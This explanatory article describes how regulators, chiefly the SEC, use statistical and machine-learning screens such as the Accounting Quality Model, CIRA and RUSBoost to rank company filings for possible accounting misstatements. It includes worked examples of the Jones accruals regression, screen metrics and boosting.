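# Machine-learning fraud screens and how securities regulators use data to watch company filings

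## What is a fraud screen, and what does a regulator run it on?

A fraud screen is a statistical model that scores companies by how likely their published accounts are to contain a material error, so that a regulator can decide which ones its staff should examine. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) receives the accounts of every listed company and publishes a notice when it takes a company to court or to an administrative hearing over its accounts. Most fraud screens are built by comparing the accounts with these notices to find what the challenged accounts had in common.

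One reason to use a screen is that regulators have too few people to read every filing in full. *Improved Documentation and Guidance Can Help Strengthen Corporation Finance's Disclosure Review Program* (2025), an audit by the SEC's Office of Inspector General, reports that just under 300 employees work in the programme that reviews filings from more than 7,400 companies. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the SEC to review each company at least once every three years. Over fiscal 2023 and 2024, the staff completed 6,695 reviews of annual reports, or about eleven a year for each person in the programme. They also screened 9,531 filings connected with share offerings, mergers and shareholder votes. Most of the annual reviews covered the financial statements and related disclosures, and staff considered the whole report only in limited cases. Between February 2025 and the audit's publication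 that August, 27 of the programme's 299 employees left or agreed to leave.

In a review of this kind, which is not an investigation, accountants and lawyers read what the company filed and send a letter asking about anything unclear or missing. The three-year rule sets the minimum frequency of reviews, and the staff choose which companies to review sooner. The Act requires them to weigh whether the company has issued a material correction to earlier results, how volatile its share price is, how large it is, whether it is an emerging company with an unusual price-to-earnings ratio, whether its operations affect a whole sector of the economy, and "any other factors" the SEC considers relevant, which could include a model's score.

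### The filings

The main document is the annual report on Form 10-K, which companies have filed since 1935. It contains the year's financial statements, checked by an outside auditor, and management's written account of the business. Since 1970 companies have also filed quarterly reports on Form 10-Q for the first three quarters of the year, while the 10-K covers the fourth. A 10-Q is due 40 or 45 days after the quarter ends, depending on the type of company. An independent accountant reviews its figures but does not audit them, so gives no opinion on whether they present the company fairly. The SEC's proposed rule *Semiannual Reporting* (2026) estimates that 5,976 companies filed 10-Ks in 2024 and must also file 10-Qs. That count excludes most foreign companies and the issuers of asset-backed securities, which don't have to file quarterly reports.

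The SEC's proposal would let companies file half-yearly reports on a new Form 10-S instead of quarterly ones. It was still a proposal in late November 2026, when Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) appeared. A fraud screen would have fewer reports a year to analyze from each company that chose this option. The SEC acknowledges in its economic analysis that auditors who do less work between annual audits may be slower to find some misstatements. The change would have less effect on models that score firm-years, because a firm-year is one company's report for one fiscal year and companies would still file the annual 10-K.

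For most of the SEC's history, a person had to find each figure on the page and copy it out. Bauguess (2017), then the agency's acting chief economist, recalled in the speech *The Role of Big Data, Machine Learning, and AI in Assessing Risks* that paper still dominated its reporting systems when he arrived almost a decade earlier. XBRL (eXtensible Business Reporting Language) changed this for company accounts. In this format, every number in the financial statements carries a standard tag that software can read. One company may report "net sales" and another "revenue", but if both use the same tag, a program can put the two numbers in one column, along with those of several thousand other companies, without anyone reading the pages.

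The SEC opened a voluntary XBRL programme in 2005 and made tagging compulsory in 2009. Companies with more than $5 billion in publicly held shares went first, starting with reports for periods ending on or after 15 June 2009, and the rest followed in two later stages, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner. Filers at first produced an ordinary document and a separate tagged copy. In 2018 the SEC adopted Inline XBRL, which puts the tags in the document people read, and phased it in. By June 2026, 43 of the 55 forms and schedules filed under the main disclosure provisions required at least some machine-readable data, according to the SEC's *Semi-Annual Report to Congress Regarding Public and Internal Use of Machine-Readable Data* (2026).

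Tagging makes numbers comparable but doesn't verify them. An invented revenue figure carries the same tag as an accurate one. The best-known academic models use Compustat, a commercial database of company accounts with figures that go back well before 2009, so researchers did not have to wait for XBRL.

### Accruals, misstatements and enforcement releases

Many screens, including the SEC's first, look hardest at the gap between profit and cash. Accounts record a sale when the company has earned it, which may be months before the money arrives. Suppose a company whose fiscal year ends on 31 December delivers goods for $100 that month, and the customer pays in March. Leaving costs aside, the sale runs through the books like this:

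| | Profit | Cash | Accrual |
|---|---|---|---|
| December: the company delivers the goods and books the sale | $100 | $0 | +$100 |
| March: the customer pays | $0 | $100 | −$100 |
| Both years together | $100 | $100 | $0 |

Accruals are the part of reported profit that is not cash received or paid in the period. In a speech titled *Risk Modeling at the SEC*, Lewis (2012), then the agency's chief economist, defined a company's total accruals as the difference between its free cash flow and its income before extraordinary items. Accruals are not suspicious in themselves, and without them a company's profit would fluctuate with the timing of its customers' payments. But recording a sale in December that the customer will pay for in March requires judgment about whether the goods really changed hands and whether the customer will pay, while recording the March payment requires little.

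A made-up credit sale recorded in December looks exactly like a real one, but the payment due in March never arrives. The unpaid invoice stays on the books until the company writes it off or hides it behind another invented sale, so accruals that keep growing faster than the business are a reason to look closer. They are a weak reason on their own, because a company that is expanding quickly or giving customers longer to pay will show the same pattern. Distinguishing the accruals that managers chose from those that ordinary business produced requires its own statistical estimate.

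The outcome a screen is meant to predict also needs careful definition. A misstatement is a material error in published accounts, meaning one big enough to matter to an investor. Fraud is a deliberate misstatement. It is seldom possible to tell from the numbers alone whether a misstatement was deliberate. A clerk who counts a warehouse twice and an executive who invents the same amount of stock raise the inventory figure equally. A restatement is a corrected version of accounts a company has already published, and it can result from an honest mistake as easily as from fraud.

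Accountants call steering reported profit "earnings management", and Lewis pointed out that the term covers both aggressive choices within the accounting rules and fraudulent ones outside them. A screen that picks out unusual accruals will therefore also flag companies that have broken no rule.

Researchers need a list of known cases to train and test a model, and in the United States most take it from the SEC's Accounting and Auditing Enforcement Releases, or AAERs. The SEC issues an AAER when it brings an enforcement action over financial reporting, either as a lawsuit in federal court or as an administrative proceeding. Walker (2021), in *Critique of an Article on Machine Learning in the Detection of Accounting Fraud*, called the AAER the best available stand-in for accounting fraud and noted that the action typically orders the company to restate. The stand-in is imperfect because researchers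 label a firm-year with no AAER as clean, even if there was a fraud that nobody caught.

The supply of new cases also depends on how many the agency chooses to bring. Cornerstone Research's *SEC Accounting and Auditing Enforcement Activity* counts 10 accounting and auditing actions begun in 2025, 68 percent fewer than in 2024 and a fifth of the yearly average over the previous eight years. This was the first year under a new chair, and the head of enforcement has said that the number of cases is not the aim, so the drop is not good evidence that company accounts suddenly improved. If the drop lasts, future models will have very few recent frauds to train on.

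### Training a model and testing it on later years

A screen usually relies on a classifier, a program that sorts cases into groups by giving each one a score. The classifier is trained on a large table. Each row is a firm-year, and the columns hold figures from that year's accounts, such as total assets, inventories and money owed by customers. Another column holds a 1 if an AAER covers that year and a 0 if none does. The training algorithm adjusts the model so that, as far as possible, rows marked 1 score higher than rows marked 0. The trained model can then score a new report before anyone knows whether an AAER will cover it.

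Bauguess explained why detecting fraud is harder than using similar methods to recommend products to shoppers. A retailer has a complete record of what each customer bought. Fraud, he said, is something "you don't see" until it's found, so the column of ones and zeros that records it is incomplete.

A flexible model can also fit chance patterns in its training data. If three of the known frauds happened to be at mid-sized firms with no long-term debt, the model may flag that combination and perform very well on the data used to train it. Researchers therefore test a model on firm-years outside its training data. These should come from later years, because a regulator has to score this year's reports with a model built on past ones. In the test that Walker re-ran, researchers first trained the model on fiscal years 1991 to 2001. They then used it to score every company for 2003 and counted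 how many companies in the top 1 percent of scores had an AAER covering that year. They repeated the exercise for each year up to 2008.

The year 2002 is left out because AAERs come out long after the accounts they concern, and a fair test must not give the model information that nobody had at the time. For example, the SEC's action against Delphi Corporation, a maker of car parts, covered 2000 to 2004, but the agency didn't issue the release until 2006. Someone building a screen in 2003 could not have marked Delphi's 2001 accounts as fraudulent, so even a two-year gap gives a model some hindsight.

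### How rare fraud is, and how to score a screen

The dataset behind that test is the most widely used one for US companies. Yang Bao and four colleagues assembled it for a 2020 paper, and it holds 146,045 firm-years from 1991 to 2014. AAERs cover 964 of them, or about 0.7 percent, an average of about 40 known cases a year among some 6,100 companies. Those 964 firm-years come from only 413 separate AAERs, because a fraud often runs for two years or more.

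For a smaller picture, take 1,000 companies, of which seven have misstated their accounts and will later appear in an AAER. A screen flags the 50 with the highest scores. The numbers in this table are invented, apart from the base rate:

| | Recorded case | No recorded case | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4 | 46 | 50 |
| Not flagged | 3 | 947 | 950 |
| Total | 7 | 993 | 1,000 |

The 46 companies in the top row with no recorded case are false positives. Lewis warned that each one burdens both the company that comes under suspicion and the staff who spend time on it. Precision is the share of flagged companies that turn out to be recorded cases, here 4 out of 50, or 8 percent. Recall is the share of recorded cases that the screen flagged, here 4 out of 7, or 57 percent.

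This screen's 8 percent precision is more than eleven times better than chance, since 50 companies drawn at random would contain a third of a case on average. With only seven cases to find, even a perfect ranking would reach a precision of just 14 percent on a list of 50. A shorter list can reach a higher precision but usually misses more cases. Plain accuracy, the share of all companies put in the right group, is misleading because a screen that never flagged any company would score 99.3 percent, higher than this screen's 95.1 percent.

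Precision and recall depend on the cutoff the regulator chooses, but the AUC ("area under the curve") does not. It is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen fraud case above a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. Seven fraud cases and 993 clean companies make 6,951 such pairs, and a model with an AUC of 0.8 ranks the fraud case higher in about 5,560 of them.

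The AUC can make a screen look more useful than it is because it averages over the whole list. If the seven misstating companies rank 101st to 107th out of 1,000, each ranks above 893 of the 993 clean companies. That gives an AUC of 0.90, which most researchers in this field would consider a good result. But a regulator with time to examine only the top 50 companies would find none of the seven.

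When only seven companies in a thousand are recorded cases, most of the companies that even a good screen flags will have no case against them. A high score therefore cannot show whether a particular company has misstated its accounts, but examiners can use it to decide which files to open first. Those who work down from the top of a good ranking will find far more real cases than those who choose at random. The SEC's economists have described their own models similarly. Lewis said it would be "far from" the truth to claim the agency had built a model that detects fraud. Bauguess said a machine's prediction "cannot – and should not – be the sole basis of an enforcement action", which still needs witnesses or documents.

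## How did the SEC's Accounting Quality Model work?

The SEC's first screen for company accounts was the Accounting Quality Model (AQM), which Lewis described in December 2012 while his staff were still building it. They had already built a model that used hedge funds' performance figures to select fund advisers for review, and Lewis said its success encouraged them to try something similar with company filings. The AQM was meant to measure how much a company's accounts differed from its competitors', especially in the accruals that managers could influence.

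The SEC did not publish the model's variables because it wanted to keep the tool effective for surveillance, according to *The SEC's Renewed Focus on Accounting Fraud* (Boyle, Boyle and Carpenter, 2014). Lewis's speech is the fullest public account of the design, which starts from a method that accounting researchers had already used for two decades.

### The Jones regression

To isolate the accruals that managers chose, researchers estimate the accruals that ordinary business would have produced and subtract them from the company's total. They call the remainder discretionary accruals.

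The usual way to estimate discretionary accruals comes from Jones (1991), *Earnings Management During Import Relief Investigations*. Jones first used it to test whether companies understated their profit during investigations by the US International Trade Commission. Companies have reason to look weak during these investigations because the commission can recommend protection from foreign competitors. Jones found that discretionary accruals lowered profit more than expected in the year the commission completed its investigation.

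The textbook chapter *Earnings management* sets out the equation, which in slightly simpler notation is:

TA = α₁(1/A) + α₂ΔREV + α₃PPE + ε

A is the company's total assets at the end of the previous year. TA is this year's total accruals, ΔREV is the change in revenue since last year, and PPE is the value of property, plant and equipment before depreciation. Dividing TA, ΔREV and PPE by A puts large and small companies on the same scale. The equation includes the change in revenue because unpaid customer invoices, inventory and bills owed to suppliers tend to grow with sales. It includes PPE because depreciation, the yearly charge for wear on equipment, lowers profit although no cash leaves the company. The residual, ε, is the part of scaled accruals that the other terms don't explain.

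The three α's are weights, and a regression finds the values that minimize the sum of the squared residuals. Jones estimated them separately for each company from its own history. Researchers now typically estimate them for each industry in each year (Breuer and Schütt, 2021, *Accounting for uncertainty*) and then use them to predict each company's normal accruals.

Take an invented maker of garden tools that began the year with assets of $1,000 million. Its revenue grew by $100 million, and its plant cost $500 million. Customers owed it $60 million more at the end of the year than at the start, and it held $25 million more stock. It also owed its suppliers $15 million more and charged $30 million of depreciation. Its total accruals were therefore 60 + 25 − 15 − 30 = $40 million, or 4 percent of assets. Suppose a regression on the whole industry that year gave weights of 2, 0.10 and −0.06,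 with assets measured in millions:

| | Calculation | Share of assets | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size term | 2 × 1/1,000 | 0.2% | $2m |
| Revenue growth | 0.10 × 100/1,000 | 1.0% | $10m |
| Plant | −0.06 × 500/1,000 | −3.0% | −$30m |
| Normal accruals | Sum of the three | −1.8% | −$18m |
| Actual total accruals | From the accounts | 4.0% | $40m |
| Discretionary accruals | Actual minus normal | 5.8% | $58m |

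A toolmaker with this much plant and growth would normally have reported profit $18 million below its cash flow, but this one reported profit $40 million above it. The method attributes the whole $58 million difference to managers' accounting choices.

In 1995 Patricia Dechow, Richard Sloan and Amy Sweeney proposed subtracting the growth in customers' unpaid bills from the growth in revenue, because managers can inflate sales on credit more easily than sales for cash. This change is now standard. With the same weights, the toolmaker's revenue term falls from $10 million to $4 million, and its discretionary accruals rise to $64 million. Dechow and colleagues acknowledged that this version implicitly treats every change in credit sales as earnings management. The toolmaker would look worse than under the original equation even if its unpaid bills had grown only because it won a large retailer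 that takes 90 days to pay.

Breuer and Schütt object that the standard approach treats any error in predicting normal accruals as a manager's choice. They used Bayesian statistics to estimate a range of plausible normal accruals for each company rather than a single figure, and the ranges were wide. They concluded that much of the abnormal accruals in earlier studies probably reflected researchers' uncertainty about what was normal. For instance, if the toolmaker's plausible range ran from −$80 million to $45 million, its actual accruals of $40 million would fall inside it, and the $58 million residual would be weak evidence of a manager's choice. Researchers have continued to refine the equation, and Fiechter and Wallmeier (2026) derive another Bayesian estimate of discretionary accruals that connects to several of its extensions.

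### What the AQM added

The Jones regression contains nothing about a company's motives or its other accounting habits. Lewis's economists put both into the estimation. Their model explained total accruals with a large set of factors, some standing for ordinary business and others for managers' discretion. Lewis gave no equation, but his description amounts to this:

Total accruals = ordinary business + risk indicators + risk inducers + unexplained remainder

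Risk indicators are directly associated with earnings management. One of Lewis's examples was a company whose accounting choices lead it to report high profits to shareholders while its tax choices produce low taxable income. Companies may lawfully calculate the two differently, but a wide gap suggests the profit reported to shareholders depends on generous assumptions. Another example was a high proportion of off-balance-sheet transactions, which keep debts or assets out of a company's main accounts. Lewis said the vast majority of companies use them for legitimate reasons, although many of the largest accounting scandals involved them.

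He also wanted to capture conflict with the outside auditor, which the model could measure through changes of auditor and late results. Some evidence supported this choice. Boyle and colleagues cite a 2010 study of US fraud cases by the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission, which found that 26 percent of companies with fraudulent accounts had changed auditors, against 12 percent of other companies. Even so, a change of auditor is weak evidence of fraud by itself. If seven of 1,000 companies are fraudulent, those rates imply that about two of the fraudulent companies and 119 of the others would have changed auditors.

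Risk inducers are circumstances that give managers a strong reason to make the reported results look better. For example, a company may be losing market share or earning less than its competitors. Lewis thought the temptation was greatest when managers believed the trouble was temporary, since they could inflate this year's profit and accept a lower one later.

With these factors in the equation, two companies with identical accruals can receive different estimates. Suppose that a second toolmaker has exactly the same sales, plant and accruals as the first. The first has just changed auditors and is losing customers to rivals, while the second has the same auditor as before and a growing share of the market:

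| | Jones regression, both companies | With added factors, first toolmaker | With added factors, second toolmaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary business | −$18m | −$18m | −$18m |
| Risk indicators | Not included | $22m | $0 |
| Risk inducers | Not included | $13m | $0 |
| Unexplained remainder | $58m | $23m | $58m |
| Total accruals | $40m | $40m | $40m |
| Discretionary accruals | $58m | $35m | $0 |

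The table's figures are invented and simplified in two ways. They hold the weights on ordinary business fixed, although a real re-estimation would also shift them. They also leave the unexplained remainder out of discretionary accruals, because Lewis did not explain how the AQM treated it.

If the AQM did leave it out, it would raise fewer false alarms about companies like the second toolmaker, whose accruals are high for some reason the model does not include. But a company could then invent sales and still receive a low score if it kept its auditor and filed on time.

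The design also depends on someone classifying each factor correctly. A company that is losing customers may pile up unsold stock, which raises its accruals without any manipulation. A model that classes lost market share as a risk inducer will attribute those accruals to managers' choices. Breuer and Schütt's results suggest that this is a problem, because their statistical procedure gave the most weight to models that controlled for performance, financing and volatility when predicting normal accruals. Lewis said staff experience and the accounting literature should guide the classification.

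### Comparison with competitors

In June 2012, six months before the speech, Lewis said that any such analysis should address two questions (Hamilton, 2012, *SEC Chief Economist Describes Risk Assessment Initiative*). One was how a firm compares with others in the same business. The other was whether staff could use information on all registrants, meaning everyone who files with the SEC, to identify outliers in each line of business.

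The AQM compared companies within an industry and took account of conditions at the time. If a downturn makes builders' customers pay late, unpaid invoices will grow across the industry. Each builder would look suspicious when compared with its own earlier years, but most would look ordinary beside other builders in the same year.

Comparing a company with its competitors works less well when most of the industry has adopted the same aggressive practice, because the practice then looks normal. Lewis recognized that companies in an industry might have similar accounting because of the nature of their business or because they had made similar choices. He said the model accommodated such industry-level effects, but did not say how it would tell the two causes apart. A company can also differ from its competitors for innocent reasons. Breuer and Schütt found that the way accruals behave varies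 more by company than by industry or year, so an industry average may be a poor guide to what is normal for one company.

The model used a score to rank companies by risk and listed the factors that made each one an outlier, according to Financier Worldwide's *The SEC's renewed focus on accounting fraud* (2015). The SEC first intended it for the Division of Corporation Finance, whose staff review filings and could use the factors to decide where to start reading. The SEC also intended it for the Division of Enforcement, which investigates possible violations. Some companies would rank highest even in a year when none had misstated anything, so staff could not tell from the ranking alone how many companies deserved attention.

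An unusual score could reflect understated profit as well as inflated profit. Boyle and colleagues told auditors to check for both because the Jones method picks up discretionary accruals in either direction. One indicator they list, drawn from Lewis's public comments, involves both. A company records more bad debts in a profitable year and fewer in a year of losses, which makes its results look steadier than they were.

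Lewis emphasized SEC staff's role in the design. His economists ran the usual academic test of how well a model predicts AAERs, but they also asked staff across the agency what they had learned from working with companies' financial reports. The economists could then add or remove factors and adapt the model to different divisions. In the presentation *Leveraging Data and Analytics at the SEC to Assess Risk*, Bauguess (2016) described the general procedure for building the agency's risk tools. Experts explain the market, economists turn that knowledge into measurements and fit a model to historical data, and the results of using the model inform the next version.

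Lewis also acknowledged a perception among academics that standard models often fail to identify earnings management reliably. He used "false positive" to mean a company that the model had wrongly identified as an outlier. Earnings management can be lawful, so by his definition the model is correct when it flags a company with aggressive but lawful accounting. A reviewer might well want to ask that company for clearer disclosure, but an investigator looking for fraud would have wasted time on it. The same list could therefore be useful to one division and consist mostly of false alarms for another.

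### From "RoboCop" to CIRA

In February 2013 the *Financial Times* called the AQM "Robocop" and reported that the SEC was about to roll it out against fraud, and that it was expected to be in use that year. Two months later, according to Boyle and colleagues, an interview with Lewis described the model as fully automated: it would process a filing on the day it arrived and have a report available within 24 hours of the filing's appearance on EDGAR, the SEC's public database. That July the SEC named the AQM among the tools for a new task force on financial reporting.

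The system was less finished than this suggested. Lewis left the SEC in May 2014, and in June the agency's enforcement director, Andrew Ceresney, admitted that the model was still a prototype, according to *Danger, Will Robinson?* (2014), a note by the law firm Perkins Coie. The following year, Lewis told an audience in Frankfurt that "it already works pretty well," according to Werner's *RoboCop* (2015), which also repeated the claim that every registrant received a risk score within 24 hours. These accounts don't necessarily conflict, since a prototype can score filings quickly before anyone relies on the scores. But the 24-hour figure doesn't show that the scores were accurate.

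It is also unclear whether the AQM ever analyzed text as well as numbers. WilmerHale, another law firm, described it as having a text component and a data component. But in 2015, Financier Worldwide and Werner both described text analysis as a planned addition that would draw on Lewis's research on the language of fraudulent filings. WilmerHale also reported an SEC official's assurance that anomalies alone would not lead to an informal inquiry.

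By then the SEC had absorbed the AQM into a larger tool called Corporate Issuer Risk Assessment, or CIRA. Mark Flannery, who became chief economist in September 2014, called CIRA the AQM "on steroids" in an interview published as FEI Daily's *DERA, CIRA, and XBRL at the SEC* (2015). Staff could see about 100 measures of each company on a dashboard and compare any of them with those of similar companies. Flannery said that CIRA kept the AQM's work on accruals and added share price performance, shareholder returns, earnings growth and information about the board. It also included dozens of textbook ratios such as return on assets, which is profit divided by what the company owns. Another measure compared inventory growth with sales, because inventory that grows much faster than sales may be overvalued or may not exist.

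According to Bauguess in *Has Big Data Made Us Lazy?*, CIRA had more than 230 measures by October 2016. He listed measures of earnings quality, earnings smoothing, auditor activity, tax treatments, key financial ratios and managers' actions. Several of these resemble the risk indicators in Lewis's speech. Bauguess said that CIRA relied on classical statistical modelling, and he discussed it separately from the machine-learning programs that the SEC was by then running on the text of filings.

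CIRA also gave staff more choice than a single ranking would. Ceresney (2016) explained in *Directors Forum 2016 Keynote Address* that its dashboards let staff compare a company with its peers, focus on a particular anomaly or list companies that met criteria they had set. Because the SEC had built the tool itself, staff could also change the cutoffs. That flexibility makes judgment more important. If staff treated the most extreme 5 percent of companies on each of 230 measures as outliers, the average company would be an outlier on 11 or 12 of them. Staff would then have to decide which outliers matter together, such as rising inventory at a company that has also just changed its auditor. Flannery said the tool was "useless without the expertise of the staff who uses" it, and he disliked the RoboCop nickname because it implied otherwise.

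Flannery said in 2015 that CIRA's data came mainly from commercial databases, with some XBRL figures added. CIRA therefore relied less on XBRL than press coverage of the AQM had suggested; the *Financial Times* had called the AQM one of the boldest uses yet of the tags. Flannery expected CIRA to use more XBRL data as more years of tagged reports accumulated. The choice of data affected which companies staff could examine, because commercial databases had less information on small firms. Flannery estimated that tagging had increased by about a third the number of companies whose financial statements the SEC could supply as data.

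The SEC's economists tested the AQM against past AAERs, but Lewis did not give the results in his speech. Flannery, Ceresney and Bauguess gave no precision, recall or AUC in their later accounts of CIRA either, so readers cannot use these accounts to compare the tools with the academic models. Bauguess gave one test result in his 2017 speech, but it was for a different program, which used machine learning on filings by investment advisers. That program was five times better than random at finding language that could merit a referral to enforcement. For example, if 1 percent of those filings deserved a referral, about 5 percent of the ones it flagged would.

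## How do machine-learning models look for fraud in raw accounting numbers?

The SEC did not publish the AQM's variables, but academic researchers publish theirs, and some also release their data and code. For years, most academic models used a small set of financial ratios that accounting experts chose because inflating profit is likely to distort them. The usual benchmark, a 2011 model by Patricia Dechow and three colleagues, is a logistic regression, which multiplies each ratio by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Its ratios include the change in receivables (the money that customers owe), the change in return on assets, and the proportion of "soft" assets, meaning everything except cash and property, plant and equipment.

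Bao, Ke and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Accounting Fraud in Publicly Traded U.S. Firms*, gave their model raw items instead of ratios. A raw item is a figure as it appears in the accounts, such as $80 million of inventory. They explained why in *Introducing Machine Learning to Corporate Fraud Detection* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. Managers commit fraud in secret, so theories about why they do it may be incomplete, and experts who rely on those theories may overlook useful ratios. Reducing many figures to a few ratios can also discard information. Suppose one company has receivables of $20 million on sales of $100 million, and another has $2 billion on $10 billion. Both have a ratio of 20 percent. If that level were a warning sign at small companies but normal at large ones, a model given only the ratio could not learn the difference.

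There were also arguments for using ratios. Experts had picked them using theories about when managers have a reason to cheat, and a model that can combine raw figures freely runs a greater risk of fitting chance patterns. Bao and colleagues said it was unclear in advance whether ratios or raw figures would work better.

The 28 raw items in the 2020 study are the components of 14 expert ratios, so accounting theory still determined which figures the model could use. They include inventories and total debt from the balance sheet, sales and cost of goods sold from the income statement, and the share price at the end of the fiscal year. All 28 describe a single year, while several of the ratios measure change since the year before. A model that receives only the raw items therefore gains information about a company's size but loses information about recent changes, such as a doubling of receivables.

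### The financial kernel

Mark Cecchini and three colleagues had already found a way to start from raw items without giving up ratios, in *Detecting Management Fraud in Public Companies* (2010). They listed 40 items that earlier fraud studies had used and dropped any that was missing for more than a quarter of their sample, which left 23. Their model then formed ratios from every possible pair. Bao, Ke and colleagues (2015), in *Detecting Accounting Frauds in Publicly Traded U.S. Firms*, an early draft of the 2020 study, give the recipe. For items i and j in years 1 and 2, the model calculates:

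u₁ᵢ/u₁ⱼ, u₁ⱼ/u₁ᵢ, u₂ᵢ/u₂ⱼ, u₂ⱼ/u₂ᵢ, (u₁ᵢu₂ⱼ)/(u₁ⱼu₂ᵢ), (u₁ⱼu₂ᵢ)/(u₁ᵢu₂ⱼ)

Suppose a company's receivables rise from $100 million to $180 million while its sales rise from $1,000 million to $1,200 million. The six ratios are then:

| | Receivables ÷ sales | Sales ÷ receivables |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 0.10 | 10.00 |
| Year 2 | 0.15 | 6.67 |
| Year 2 relative to year 1 | 1.50 | 0.67 |

The 1.50 means that receivables grew by half relative to sales, as they would if a company invented credit sales. No one had to specify this calculation for the model. The draft used 24 items, which make 276 pairs and therefore 1,656 ratios.

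A support vector machine (SVM) sorts companies using these ratios. It treats each company as a point in a space with one dimension per ratio and finds the boundary that leaves the widest margin between the known frauds and the clean companies. If φ(x) is company x's list of ratios, the score is w·φ(x) + b, where w holds a weight for each ratio and b is a constant. The score is positive on one side of the boundary and negative on the other.

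The kernel, K(x, z) = φ(x)·φ(z), measures how similar two companies are. An SVM can find the boundary from these similarities without the coordinates of every point. Researchers in other fields use general-purpose kernels that contain no knowledge of the subject, but Cecchini and colleagues wrote a "financial kernel" that compares companies by their ratios and changes in ratios.

Comparing companies in pairs makes training very slow on large datasets, so Cecchini and colleagues trained on each fraud and the clean companies from the same industry and year. The score is also a weighted sum, so it can't directly express a rule such as "rising receivables matter only at companies that are short of cash" unless one of the ratios happens to capture it.

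### RUSBoost, step by step

A decision tree can express that rule. It is a series of yes-or-no questions, each comparing one item with a threshold, such as whether receivables exceed $75 million. Each answer determines the next question, so a question about cash can apply only to companies with large receivables. The training algorithm picks the questions and thresholds that best separate fraud from clean cases. One small tree detects fraud poorly, so an ensemble model combines the votes of hundreds or thousands of trees.

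Bao and colleagues used RUSBoost, which Chris Seiffert and three colleagues published in 2010. It adds random undersampling (the "RUS") to AdaBoost, an older method that trains trees one after another, giving more weight to the cases that earlier trees got wrong. Without undersampling, a tree could do well by labeling every company clean.

With trees that give a plain yes or no, the algorithm works as follows:

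1. Give each of the N firm-years in the training data the same weight, wᵢ = 1/N.
2. Keep every fraud firm-year and draw a random sample of the clean ones. The 2015 draft tried drawing as many clean cases as frauds, and twice as many.
3. Train a small tree on this sample, counting each firm-year according to its weight.
4. Run the tree on the whole training set and add up the weights of the firm-years it gets wrong. This sum is the weighted error, ε.
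5. Calculate β = ε/(1 − ε). Multiply the weight of every firm-year that the tree got right by β, then rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
6. Return to step 2 with a new random sample, and stop after a set number of rounds, T.
7. Score a new company by adding up the votes: S(x) = Σ ln(1/βₜ)·hₜ(x), where hₜ(x) is 1 if tree t flags the company and 0 if it doesn't.

The table shows two rounds on ten invented companies, of which A and B are recorded frauds. Each tree applies only one test. The last column gives each company's score as a percentage of the highest possible score.

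| Company | Record | Receivables | Cash | Starting weight | After round 1 | After round 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fraud | $90m | $20m | 0.100 | 0.063 | 0.036 | 100% |
| B | Fraud | $40m | $10m | 0.100 | 0.250 | 0.143 | 58% |
| C | Clean | $30m | $8m | 0.100 | 0.063 | 0.250 | 58% |
| D | Clean | $45m | $35m | 0.100 | 0.063 | 0.036 | 0% |
| E | Clean | $55m | $15m | 0.100 | 0.063 | 0.250 | 58% |
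| F | Clean | $35m | $60m | 0.100 | 0.063 | 0.036 | 0% |
| G | Clean | $60m | $45m | 0.100 | 0.063 | 0.036 | 0% |
| H | Clean | $80m | $50m | 0.100 | 0.250 | 0.143 | 42% |
| I | Clean | $25m | $30m | 0.100 | 0.063 | 0.036 | 0% |
| J | Clean | $50m | $70m | 0.100 | 0.063 | 0.036 | 0% |

In round 1, the algorithm keeps A and B and randomly draws C, E, G and J. No single question separates the two frauds from these four clean companies. The best question is whether receivables exceed $75 million, halfway between G's $60 million and A's $90 million. A tree using that question correctly flags A and none of the four clean companies, but it misses B. When run on all ten companies, it also wrongly flags H, which was not in the sample. B and H each add 0.1 to the weighted error, for a total of 0.2, so β = 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and the tree's vote has a weight of ln 4, or 1.39.

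The weights of the eight companies that the tree classified correctly fall from 0.1 to 0.025, while B and H, which it got wrong, keep 0.1. The total is now 0.4, and dividing by it gives B and H 0.25 each and the other eight 0.0625 each. B and H together hold half the weight. The misclassified cases end up with half whatever the error, because the formula for β reduces the total weight of the correct cases to that of the wrong ones.

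Round 2 draws F, G, H and I. A tree that tests whether cash is below $25 million separates A and B from all four, but on the full set it wrongly flags C and E, two clean companies that are short of cash. Each has a weight of 0.0625, so the error is 0.125, β is 1/7 and the tree's vote counts for ln 7, or about 1.95. Both rounds' trees got two companies wrong, but this vote counts for more because round 1 classified C and E correctly, which lowered their weights.

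Only A gets both votes. B ties with C and E, so two rounds are too few. A third round would start with half the weight on C and E, and might separate them from B using a difference in, say, inventory or debt.

The toy set also suggests a weakness. Boosting concentrates on the companies whose labels earlier trees failed to predict, and some of those labels will be wrong. If C had invented its sales and nobody had found out, it would still be labeled clean. The algorithm would count the second tree's fraud prediction as an error and build the third tree with more emphasis on classifying C as clean.

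Real training sets are far less balanced. At the average rates in the 2020 dataset, eleven years would contain about 440 fraud firm-years and nearly 67,000 clean ones. If each sample had equal numbers of fraud and clean firm-years, a tree would train on only about 880. Each tree gets a new sample, so over 1,000 rounds an average clean firm-year would appear in six or seven samples.

### How Bao and colleagues set up their test

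Walker re-ran this test, with 2003 as its first test year. Each later test adds a year of training data, so the model for 2008 trains on data from 1991 to 2006. According to the draft, the data start in 1991 because older frauds might be a poor guide to newer ones. Congress gave the SEC new powers to penalize companies and executives around 1990, and share options became a much larger part of executives' pay in the following decade.

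Researchers also have to choose how many trees to use, and choosing the number that works best on the test years would give the model an unfair advantage. According to the data page that Bao, Ke and colleagues published with their code, they tried 14 settings between 100 and 3,000 trees. They trained each version on data from 1991 to 1999 and compared the AUCs for 2001, before any of the test years.

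The study then scores every company in the test year. Cecchini and colleagues had tested their SVM only on frauds and clean companies matched by industry and year. Bao and colleagues object that a regulator could not do this, because it would have to know where the frauds were before choosing the matches. In 2003 to 2005, a matched sample would have contained 2,924 of the 17,716 firm-years, and frauds would have been five times as common as in the full set.

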